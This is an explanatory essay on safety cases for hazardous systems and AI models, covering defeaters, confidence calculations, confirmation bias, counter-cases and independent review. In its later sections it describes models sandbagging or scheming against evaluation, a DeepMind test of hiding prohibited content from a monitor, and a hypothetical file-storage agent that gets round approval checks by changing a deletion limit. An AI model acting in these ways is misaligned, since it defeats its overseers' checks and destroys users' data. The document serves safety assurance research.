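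A score based on such a record, for example "three of four defeaters eliminated", can be misleading. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that a claim can score well and still be improbable if nobody has thought of the most serious defeaters.

### A checklist of defeaters

Barrett and colleagues offer AI developers a checklist of 19 questions in four groups. Each question comes with an example from an inability case about cyberattacks.

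Four questions concern faulty reasoning. One is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout the argument. For example, an author might use "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, in a stricter sense near the top of the argument than in the claims below. Another is whether the argument is circular. A developer might cite a test to show that a model lacks an ability, when the test's designers had assumed that AI systems lack it.

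Six questions are about the future, such as whether attackers might have tools nobody knows about. Three are about completeness, including whether separate safety cases make compatible assumptions. The last six are about biases in the authors' judgment. For instance, the authors may have tested for a dangerous ability with an unusually difficult task, so the model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

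The checklist's questions vary in quality. An author can answer the question about consistent terms by searching the document for each use of a term such as "uplift". But another question is whether the author has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and a single sentence saying so would satisfy it without making anything safer. A company could prevent this by requiring every answer to name the passage checked and any defeater found.

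A general checklist also can't include doubts specific to one system. Writers can extend it by collecting defeaters from past cases. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies such defeaters.

### The arithmetic of confidence

A team will still have some doubt about each part of the argument after resolving the defeaters it knows about, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues show this with a fragment of the cyberattack case, which claims that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. The company would need to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more.

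The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. Three are the links from evidence to each of those three claims. Three more are side-claims about that evidence, and the last is the side-claim that joins the three claims to the conclusion. If the components are independent and the team has the same confidence p in each, its overall confidence is p multiplied by itself seven times. For 95% overall:

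p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

The second method adds up the doubts. The doubt about each component is 1 − p, and seven of them must come to no more than 5%:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Either way, the team needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 100 components, it would need about 99.95% in each. When Barrett and colleagues tried lower figures, with 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the first method gave 20% overall. The second gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

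The second method does not need to assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. The chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. Subtracting the summed doubts from 1 therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for confidence that every component is right, provided the individual figures are right.

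Multiplying confidence in each component assumes that the components fail independently, but in this fragment the same staff and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. If seven components each have a 1% chance of being wrong and only ever fail together, overall confidence is 99%, while multiplication understates it at about 93%. When the author offers two pieces of evidence as backups for each other, assuming independence overstates confidence if they share a cause of error, as with the laboratories that used the same faulty meter.

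Both methods also penalise thoroughness. When an author writes down a hidden assumption and gives it 98% confidence, the overall figure falls, even though the argument is now more complete. Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets analysts correct for this by hand, but the result then depends partly on how generous the analyst is.

It is also hard to know where a figure like 99.3% would come from. Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated how likely a system was to fail, discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine still appeared to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

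### NASA's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines twelve proposed methods. Five use Bayesian networks, in which the analyst links claims and evidence and estimates how the probability of each depends on the others. Six are based on related theories that distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The last uses weighted averages.

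Most of the proposals came with an example in which the method gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to a fair test.

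One method scored how sufficient the evidence was on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway gave it a system with 21 hazards and made a few changes:

| Evidence | Score for the top-level claim |
|---|---|
| The evidence is reasonably good for all 21 hazards. | 0.801 |
| The evidence for one hazard drops from 0.80 to 0.05. | 0.765 |
| The evidence for that hazard is still 0.05, but the analyst lists 19 of the others as a single hazard. | 0.079 |
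| The evidence is good for all 21 hazards, but the system's operating history counts strongly against safety. | 0.777 |

The method rated the argument acceptable in every row except the third. An engineer relying on it could therefore approve a system with almost no evidence that one hazard was under control, because good evidence about the other hazards hid the gap. Yet combining entries in the hazard log, without changing the system, made the same argument unacceptable. Six of the twelve methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way, and the results of three depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards.

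In another method, the analyst enters how confident they are that the hazard list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that figure from 99.9% to 0.1%, as if the analyst were almost certain that the list was incomplete, the method still gave 86% confidence that the system was safe, down from 90%.

A third method assessed how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. It gave the same rating to a system whose most frequent failure was trivial and one whose most frequent failure was the most severe.

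The proposals contained little evidence that the methods work in practice. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, whose judgments differed from the method's results by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as a student's own judgments varied when repeated. But the team had used the same data to set up the method. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it would.

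### The case for calculating anyway

Graydon and Holloway agree that the counterexamples could be rare and that an imperfect method could still be useful, but they want studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments before anyone relies on one of these methods to approve a critical system. They also argue that an unreliable number may be worse than an unreliable verbal judgment, because people tend to trust numbers more. This is their reply to the defence that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and have nothing better.

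Barrett and colleagues give a different reason for doing the calculation. They accept that credible figures are very difficult to obtain, but say the exercise produces better safety cases. That is plausible, because a team that has to put a figure on "the company will take the model offline within one day" must consider whether executives would really withdraw a profitable product that quickly. But the team might also think of this by listing its doubts without scoring them. Finding out how much the numbers add would require comparing teams that use them with teams that don't.

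The numbers are easier to justify for deciding what to investigate first, where a mistake wastes some time, than for deciding whether to release, where a mistake could kill people. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. A sensible compromise is to use rough figures inside the team but show the person who approves the release the unresolved defeaters themselves.

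### What a failed test shows about an AI model

An inability case has a particularly wide gap between what developers measure and what they want to conclude. In the cyberattack case that Barrett and colleagues studied, anyone can check against the test records that the model did not score above an apprentice-level baseline on a set of tasks. But developers want to conclude that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

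To connect the measured claim to the useful one, the developer has to show that the tasks represent real attacks, that the testers got the best performance the model could give, that the model didn't deliberately do badly, and that attackers couldn't later improve it with their own data and tools. If any of these is false, the measured claim can be true while the useful one is false. A success would be far more informative than a failure, because breaking into a computer shows that the model can do it, while a failure may be due to a bad prompt or a missing tool.

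Engineers testing conventional software have better ways to bridge this gap, because they know how the program works and can use established theories to work out what a given kind of test lets them infer. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI developers lack such theories. Because nobody understands in detail how a large model works, developers have to test it from the outside, with random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. In their view these methods "deliver very low confidence". Their argument is about AI tests in general, but it applies especially to inability claims, which cover everything the model might do and not only what it did in the tests.

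Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and they are applying the standards of aircraft and reactors when they say "very low". A developer can do better than the minimum by showing that a model fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, even after skilled testers have tried hard to help it succeed. That is considerably stronger evidence than a low score on difficult tasks, though it still covers only one version of the model with one set of tools.

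The developer can also base the argument on something it understands better than it does the model. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument is stronger than a calculation showing that an explosion is unlikely. For AI, they recommend building separate guards that check what the model does while it runs, since engineers can design a guard to be simple enough to analyse. The developer then has a control case rather than an inability case, and needs evidence that the guard works.

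### Templates

Few AI developers have experience writing safety cases, so templates help by letting them start from a structure that specialists have already examined. Lee and colleagues distinguish a template, which structures a whole case, from a pattern, which is a reusable piece of argument for one recurring problem. Their patterns cover discovering a model's abilities through testing, judging the model when there are no agreed right answers, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

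The argument pattern for systems whose right answers aren't known shows both the value and the danger of reuse. Suppose a government wants an AI system to help evaluate bids for contracts, as in Lee and colleagues' case study. There is no official list of correct decisions, so the developer might argue instead that the system is no worse than the current process. This is reasonable if the current process is acceptable, but Lee and colleagues note that the existing systems used as baselines were often never formally certified. The author therefore still has to justify the baseline, and a template can only include a reminder to do so.

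The template behind the cyberattack case comes with eight defeaters already attached, such as the possibility that serious attacks stay secret or that evaluators under pressure choose convenient tasks. An author who uses it has to deal with these doubts or visibly leave them open. Other templates could usefully include defeaters too, because a template without them encourages authors to look only for evidence that fits its boxes.

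### Language models as authors and checkers

By 2023, researchers were exploring the use of GPT-4 to draft safety cases, and they have since used language models to fill in argument patterns and suggest defeaters. More recently, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers using models to review safety cases written in a standard diagram notation, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with automatically judging the quality of defeaters that models suggest. Quality matters because a model can produce 100 plausible defeaters in a minute, and if 95 are irrelevant, engineers may overlook the other five.

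Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely defeaters were to be right. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy produced an estimate, received a summary of the others' answers and revised its own, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts do the same.

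The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel's probabilities matched how often things happened better than the human forecasts did. They then had the panel estimate the probability of each of the eight defeaters in the cyberattack template. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that a model would scheme to resist the extra training that testers use to bring out its abilities. Across ten repeated runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

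The forecasting result is encouraging but doesn't show whether the estimates for the defeaters are right. Metaculus questions have known outcomes, while nobody has established how often evaluators choose convenient tasks. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities, which can let a forecaster match overall frequencies quite well without being good at predicting which events will happen. The close agreement between runs is even less reassuring, because all 50 "experts" were the same model. Graydon and Holloway had already observed that a method that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

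A more ordinary danger is that a language model drafting the case may cover a lack of evidence with a fluent paragraph under the right heading, perhaps citing a test that nobody ran. A tired engineer with no evidence for a claim tends to leave a blank or write something awkward, which a reviewer notices. A second model may approve the fluent paragraph because it resembles the safety cases in its training data. To guard against this, a company can forbid the model from filling in evidence boxes and require a named engineer to open each test record and confirm that it supports the claim. It is safer to use models to suggest extra defeaters, provided the engineers make their own list first, because then a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

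## Confirmation bias in the authors

Wishful thinking rarely shows in the text of a safety case, because it mostly affects what the author looks for. Suppose an engineer whose job is to show that an infusion pump is safe finds two reports on its glucose sensor. The engineer cites the one that describes accurate readings. The other describes errors in hot weather, so the engineer reads it closely, notices that the laboratory tested only eight sensors, and leaves it out. If the laboratory behind the favorable report also tested only eight, the engineer has held the unwelcome report to a stricter standard, even though every sentence in the finished safety case may be true.

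Psychologists call this confirmation bias. SKYbrary's *Confirmation Bias* (2022) describes the same double standard, in which people tend to take information that fits their view at face value and scrutinise information that might contradict it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Besnard gives the example of a flight crew left with only their faulty engine. They took a drop in vibration as good news, although it came from that engine's erratic behaviour.

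### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson of MIT advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases offshore. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued against it. Leveson (2014), in the mailing list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, summarised her reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

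1. An author who has to show that a system is safe starts from the conclusion.
2. People in that position look for support and overlook contrary evidence.
3. Their safety cases are therefore often wrong. Leveson thinks this is true of most of the published ones she has seen, but gives no count.
4. Reviewers start from the author's argument and have the same bias.
5. Regulators cannot easily correct the result. Nobody is expert in every argument a company might make, and checking takes many qualified people. Norway had about 100 staff to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

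She concludes that safety cases will protect people less well than prescriptive rules based on past accidents, unless someone finds a way to counter the bias.

Leveson proposes that authors instead try to show that the system is unsafe. A hazard analysis does this by starting from an accident and working out how it could happen. For regulators, she prefers an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires companies to carry out certain tasks, including hazard analysis, instead of letting them choose their own argument.

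Whether her first premise holds depends on how people write safety cases. The premise fits the Nimrod safety case, whose authors assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Hawkins, who teaches engineers to write safety cases, accepts that authors must also study why a system may be unsafe.

Leveson gives an example from air traffic control of how much a long list of reviewers can miss. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic wrote and checked a new standard, yet her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis. The example doesn't establish that bias caused the omissions, because she also blames the reviewers' methods, which assumed that only component failures cause accidents.

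### Experiments on the bias

Peter Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) describes an experiment in which he told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. A student who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it obeyed the rule, and grow more confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1, 2, 3, which didn't fit the guess, would have exposed the mistake at once. Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

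*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports an experiment closer to what a safety case author does. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better conducted. The researchers had swapped the studies' methods between participants, so the quality of the studies could not explain this.

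These experiments strongly support Leveson's second premise for people in general, but the size of the effect among engineers is harder to judge. Engineers have training that the students lacked, and technical questions usually provoke weaker feelings than the death penalty does, so the bias may be weaker in them. But an engineer may also have a deadline or a job at stake, which could strengthen it.

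Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that a safety case untainted by confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Neither experiment above supports a claim that strong. Hobbs's own experiment examines whether the notation authors use influences the structure of their argument. That could help a company choose a notation, but it doesn't test whether authors overlook danger.

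A direct test of confirmation bias would be simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same system with known faults, ask one group to show that it is safe and the other that it is unsafe, and count the faults each group finds. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or an equivalent one for reviewers.

The available evidence consists of individual cases. *Probative Blindness* examines historical examples of safety work that gave people unjustified confidence. The researchers chose these cases because they illustrate the problem, so the cases show that it is real but not how common it is. An engineer in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes the opposite experience. After a rail accident at Waterfall in Australia, an inquiry recommended emergency door releases for passenger trains, and the engineer set out to argue that one such system made a train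 safer. The evidence showed that the system increased the risk, so the engineer could not make that claim.

### The replies to Leveson

Peter Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that certification without safety cases exposes assessors to the same bias. An assessor gets documents full of arguments and evidence, whether or not they are called a safety case, and probably meets a couple of the people who wrote them. Ladkin knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of certification.

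Ladkin also said he had seen no systematic bias among the assessors he worked with. This is weaker evidence, because as their colleague he may share their bias. He cited a study that, by his account, found confirmation bias did not affect people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if that is right, a reader who detects every fallacy in a safety case can still fail to notice that the author left out the report on hot weather.

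Ladkin and Leveson disagreed partly about the meaning of "confirmation bias". Ladkin wanted to reserve the term for believing something more strongly because one has acted on it, and Leveson answered that psychologists do not use it that way. But Ladkin agreed that people may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it, and he considered that a bias too.

Leveson argued that a required process avoids the problem, because the company does not choose what to tell the regulator. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, disagreed. Any developer who supplies evidence can select it, and a record that a test took place shows little about whether the test was any good. Chambers's argument is stronger, because even when a rule requires a hazard analysis, the analyst still has to judge which scenarios are credible, as the seven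 teams at the ammonia plant did.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Squair, 2014) gives an example from civil aviation, which Leveson holds up as a safe industry without safety cases. Boeing and the American aviation regulator came to believe that the lithium batteries in a new aircraft were safe, and ran tests to verify this. The batteries passed but later caught fire in service, and the regulator then changed its requirements.

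Ferrell (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, thought that bias was fairly low in civil aviation. He credited overlapping reviews, in which several specialists check most of the data and at least one party is free from cost and schedule pressure. If he is right, the protection comes from who the reviewers are, and a company that uses safety cases could have it too.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore rules, defends safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). He accepts Leveson's point about bias and says it is why the British and Australian regulators challenge each offshore case so rigorously. He thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a seriously flawed example. That is a fair criticism of generalising from one accident. But if defenders call every bad case a misuse, no bad case can count as evidence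 against the method, and if misuse is common, a regulator has to treat it as a drawback of the method.

Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. The review covered perceived benefits, though, and did not compare safety cases with the approach Leveson prefers.

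Neither side has much better evidence than this. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases work. They work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success. They call confirmation bias a credible objection, but point out that most other safety activities are equally untested. They give an example of a useful study, which would compare aircraft software approved using a safety case, a detailed hazard log or conventional certification records by counting the incidents the software caused over five years. Habli and his colleagues expect observation of real projects to be more practical, because few companies would pay to do the same work three times.

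### Writing a counter-case

Companies can act on Leveson's advice and still use safety cases if they have someone write a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the top-level claim, or a step it depends on, is false or unjustified. The writer picks an essential step in the safety case and states specifically how it could be false. The writer then breaks that statement into smaller claims and looks for evidence for each. The evidence should meet the same standard as in the safety case, or the safety case's authors will dismiss the counter-case as speculation.

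Imagine an AI agent that manages a company's file storage. Its safety case claims that the agent cannot destroy customers' files without an engineer's approval. The evidence is that the approval software stopped all 500 delete commands in a test and held them until an engineer responded. The counter-case looks like this:

| Claim in the counter-case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can destroy customers' files without an engineer's approval. | This follows from the three claims below. |
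| The storage system automatically deletes files older than a set limit. | The supplier's manual describes the feature. |
| The agent can change that limit. | The permission appears in the agent's account settings. |
| The approval software ignores changes to the limit. | On a test copy, the agent cut the limit from ten years to one day. The system deleted nearly everything overnight, and no engineer received a request. |

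The counter-case is consistent with all 500 test results. The authors tested delete commands, but their claim was about the loss of files. They can fix this by removing the agent's permission to change the limit, and then test for other ways files could be lost.

Suppose the counter-case writer also notices that one engineer spends an hour a day on 300 approval requests, or 12 seconds on each. This is a good reason to doubt the approvals, but it doesn't yet show that the engineer approves harmful requests. The writer should record the doubt as a defeater and ask for a test that mixes fake harmful requests in with the real requests.

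A failed counter-case is worth only as much as the effort behind it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the case has a fatal flaw, and that a good team would find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%:

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.09

With a half-hearted team that would find the flaw only 10% of the time, it falls only to about 18%.

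The best experimental support for the method comes from *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which again used studies of the death penalty. Asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced their bias, while telling them to be fair and unbiased did not. This suggests that a specific task works better than a general request to be objective, although nobody has measured whether counter-cases make safety cases more accurate.

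Feakins and colleagues object to a related proposal that reviewers of AI systems study a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They point out that Haddon-Cave meant his Risk Cases, which the Ministry of Defence rejected, to replace safety cases. This is a good reason to avoid the name, but not evidence against arguing that a system is unsafe. Reviewers have since written three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's safety case.

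### A separate team to find defeaters

Authors who write their own counter-case may go easy on it, so a company can give the job to a separate team. The team should first be given the system and the raw evidence, and make its own list of ways the system could cause harm. It should read the safety case only after that, because an argument that covers three dangers well can distract readers from a fourth. The authors should answer each defeater in writing, and someone other than the project manager should settle disagreements.

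It also matters whether the team members believe the objections they raise. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a group member who really disagreed did more to stimulate new ideas than one who merely played the part. A manager should therefore look for engineers who already doubt the case, and judge them by whether their defeaters hold up, not by how many they produce. The experiment used small groups on short tasks, so it is only a rough guide to a team that spends months on a reactor or an AI model.

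### Assuming the accident has happened

For the storage agent, a pre-mortem of the kind that OpenAI's guidelines recommend might go like this:

1. The leader announces that it is a year from now and the agent has destroyed the files of 200 customers.
2. Each person spends ten minutes alone writing down how it happened. Working alone keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else.
3. People read out their explanations one at a time, and the leader records them without debate.
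4. The team compares the explanations with the hazard log and the safety case. Anything missing becomes a new hazard or defeater, with a named person to investigate it.

A pre-mortem makes it easier to voice doubts, because nobody has to say that the project will fail. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. The experiment did not establish whether the extra reasons were correct, which matters more to a safety team than how many there are. But a pre-mortem takes about an hour, so it is worth doing even if most sessions turn up nothing.

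### Deciding in advance what would change the conclusion

Authors can easily find a reason why a disappointing test was unfair. They can make this harder by writing down, before the test, which result would count against their claim and what they would do about it. For the storage agent, the record might read: "We will try 500 ways of destroying files. If any succeeds without approval, the agent loses permission to change or delete files until we have fixed the cause." Someone outside the team should keep a dated copy. If the authors later want to excuse a result, they have to explain in writing why their earlier rule was wrong.

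Authors can do the same for the whole argument. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna propose a sensitivity analysis before anyone issues the safety case, to find which problems with the evidence would be catastrophic for the top-level claim. In their example, an investigation finds that an engineer who verified part of the system lacked proper training. This casts doubt on all the engineer's other checks, and on whatever else the same assessor approved. A company that discovers this dependence early can have a second person repeat the most important checks.

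Medicine offers some evidence for committing in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. From about 2000, researchers had to register that measure before the trial, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a benefit. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may explain only part of the drop. There is no comparable count for safety cases.

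### Do safety cases harm AI researchers' reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that AI companies would wait for strong safety cases, also thinks that writing them would be bad for researchers' judgment. Researchers would be arguing that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He would rather they collected and reported evidence about the risks, especially if the company is likely to go ahead regardless of the safety case.

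Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a bad safety case. They argue that in older safety-critical industries, a case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They share his concern about much existing work on AI safety cases, which they think treats a model as safe because its developer could find no problem with it at deployment. Starting the case earlier would let managers ask different questions. Before training, for example, they could ask whether a new design would perform better but make the model's reasoning harder to read, while they can still choose another design.

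This answers part of the objection, since evidence of danger is easier to accept early in a project. But Feakins and colleagues describe how people should write safety cases, while Greenblatt is predicting how they would. The military authors whom Haddon-Cave criticised worked in an industry where people knew what a good case required, yet many of them still set out to confirm that the aircraft was safe.

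Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early paper on AI safety cases, reports that working on safety cases improved his thinking by making him consider faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Greenblatt's worry could still be right, since the same work could make another researcher defensive.

An AI company could test Greenblatt's claim fairly cheaply. It could give two groups of researchers the same test results for a new model, and ask one group for a safety case and the other for a report on the risks. Each researcher would then privately estimate the chance of particular failures during the first six months of internal use, such as the model deleting files without permission. If the later record showed that the safety case writers had consistently underestimated these chances and the other group had not, that would be good evidence for the claim.

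## Independent review

Authors can write counter-cases and hold pre-mortems, but they still want their safety case to succeed more than anyone else does, so mature industries also have someone independent examine it. The reviewer's effectiveness depends largely on who pays for the review, what the reviewer may see, and whether work must stop when the reviewer objects.

### Reviewers in nuclear power and defence

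A British nuclear operator usually reviews an important safety case twice before the regulator, ONR, considers it. The first review is an independent nuclear safety assessment, in which specialists from a separate department read the case and question the engineers responsible for it. The case then goes to a nuclear safety committee, which usually includes members from other organisations. The committee only gives advice, but an operator that intends to reject it must tell ONR and explain why.

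ONR then makes its own assessment. It doesn't have the staff to check every page, so its inspectors closely examine the parts of the case where a mistake would do the most harm.

Military projects often hire an Independent Safety Auditor, typically from a consultancy. The auditor reads the safety case, attends the project's safety meetings and reports any problems. QinetiQ had a similar job on the Nimrod but signed off BAE's work without reading it.

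| Reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear operator's own assessors | The operator | Everything the authors have, as well as the plant and its staff | Usually, for important changes, under the operator's procedures |
| ONR | Mostly the operators, through compulsory charges | Whatever it asks for, although it examines only a sample | Yes, by law |
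| Independent Safety Auditor | Usually the project | The safety case, hazard log and meetings, within the terms of the contract | No. The project's managers decide. |

The operator's assessors know the plant best but depend on the operator for their pay and promotion. ONR's income comes from operators too, but an operator can't withhold payment or choose a more lenient regulator. The defence auditor is in the weakest position, because a project team that dislikes a critical report may choose a different auditor next time. Operators and defence projects seldom publish what their reviewers found, so it is hard to say how many errors each arrangement catches.

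### How reviews fail

A review can fail because its terms of reference are too narrow. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump hires a consultant to check whether the pump's software meets its specification. The consultant finds that it does, and the maker then describes the pump in its brochure as "independently reviewed", although nobody outside the company has looked at the alarm or the battery. Reviewers can limit the damage by stating on the first page of their report what they did not examine.

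Late access also limits what reviewers can find. If they receive a 600-page case on Thursday and the launch is on Monday, they have time to find spelling mistakes and perhaps one serious flaw. If they do find a serious flaw, the company has to choose between cancelling the launch and explaining the flaw away.

Many reviewers also start from the authors' list of hazards instead of making their own first. For example, a reviewer might confirm that all 40 hazards on the list have controls but not notice that allergy is missing from it.

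The least useful kind of review checks only the format. Software can confirm that every claim in a diagram has evidence attached, but this check passes even if the evidence is a certificate for the wrong sensor. A manager can easily find out whether a reviewer did more by asking which claim in the case is the weakest and why.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses a proportion p of the flaws in a case, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the reviewers always miss the same flaws. The proportion that both miss is

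p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 30% of flaws and their errors are independent, both miss 0.3², or 9%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both miss

0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

or 19.5%, more than twice as many. When the first reviewer has missed a flaw, the chance that the second misses it too is 65%.

It can therefore be worth hiring a weaker reviewer who thinks differently from the first. If the second reviewer misses half of all flaws, but their errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the two together would miss 15%. For the pump, a nurse with no training in safety cases may add more than a second software engineer from the same university department.

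A company can roughly estimate the correlation between reviewers' findings by planting known flaws in a copy of the case and recording which reviewers find which. It should plant several kinds of flaw, because reviewers may find the same arithmetic mistakes but completely different missing hazards.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, runs roughly as follows:

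1. People who work under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. DeepMind would oversee the model at least as well as it oversees its employees, so a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the best humans.
3. The model would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
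4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness.
5. It would need both abilities and lacks at least one, so it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

This argument spares DeepMind from having to prove that the model is aligned, which is much harder. It also has some redundancy, because the conclusion still holds if the model has only one of the two abilities.

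DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would not catch it. DeepMind also listed many doubts about its own argument. Two of these were that AI systems may act too fast for human oversight and that DeepMind had compared the model with very few people.

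### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this case by a team of six. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a team total of roughly four person-months. As Leveson recommends, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers began by studying Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Each then read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Next, the team examined the case's scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm. They worked out four of these in detail. Two reviewers went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also read the literature DeepMind had cited, looked for counterexamples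 and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases.

Many of the eventual findings were already on at least one reviewer's list after the first reading, especially the lists of reviewers with experience in AI testing or safety assurance. A company with little time could learn a lot by having a few experienced people each read the case alone. The reviewers never fully investigated some of their early doubts, such as whether capability comes in degrees, so that a model might be able to scheme a little.

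The reviewers found gaps in every part of the scope:

| Element | What DeepMind left unclear |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the case supported a decision to deploy the model or was only research |
| System | Whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Property | How bad harm must be to count as "severe", and whether the claim covers harm without scheming |
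| Setting | Whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Period | What would show that the case no longer held, beyond a rough limit of four months for the model's immediate successors |

The reviewers had no definition of severe harm, so they defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

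The most serious gap is probably that DeepMind mainly tested the language model rather than the whole system. The reviewers divided a realistic deployment into eleven components, including the language model, memory, access controls and the people who approve the AI's work. The components around the language model can supply abilities it lacks. For example, if an engineer pastes a description of the company's network into a prompt, the language model no longer has to discover the network's layout.

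The lack of a clear expiry condition matters because DeepMind has commercial reasons to build models that undermine its safety case. Models that plan better and understand their situation better are more useful to customers, but they are also closer to having the abilities that DeepMind says its models lack.

### Counterexamples

DeepMind's demand for top human-level stealth depends on the premise that ordinary oversight stops ordinary people from causing severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases where it had failed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came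 from one change that had gone through the normal channels.

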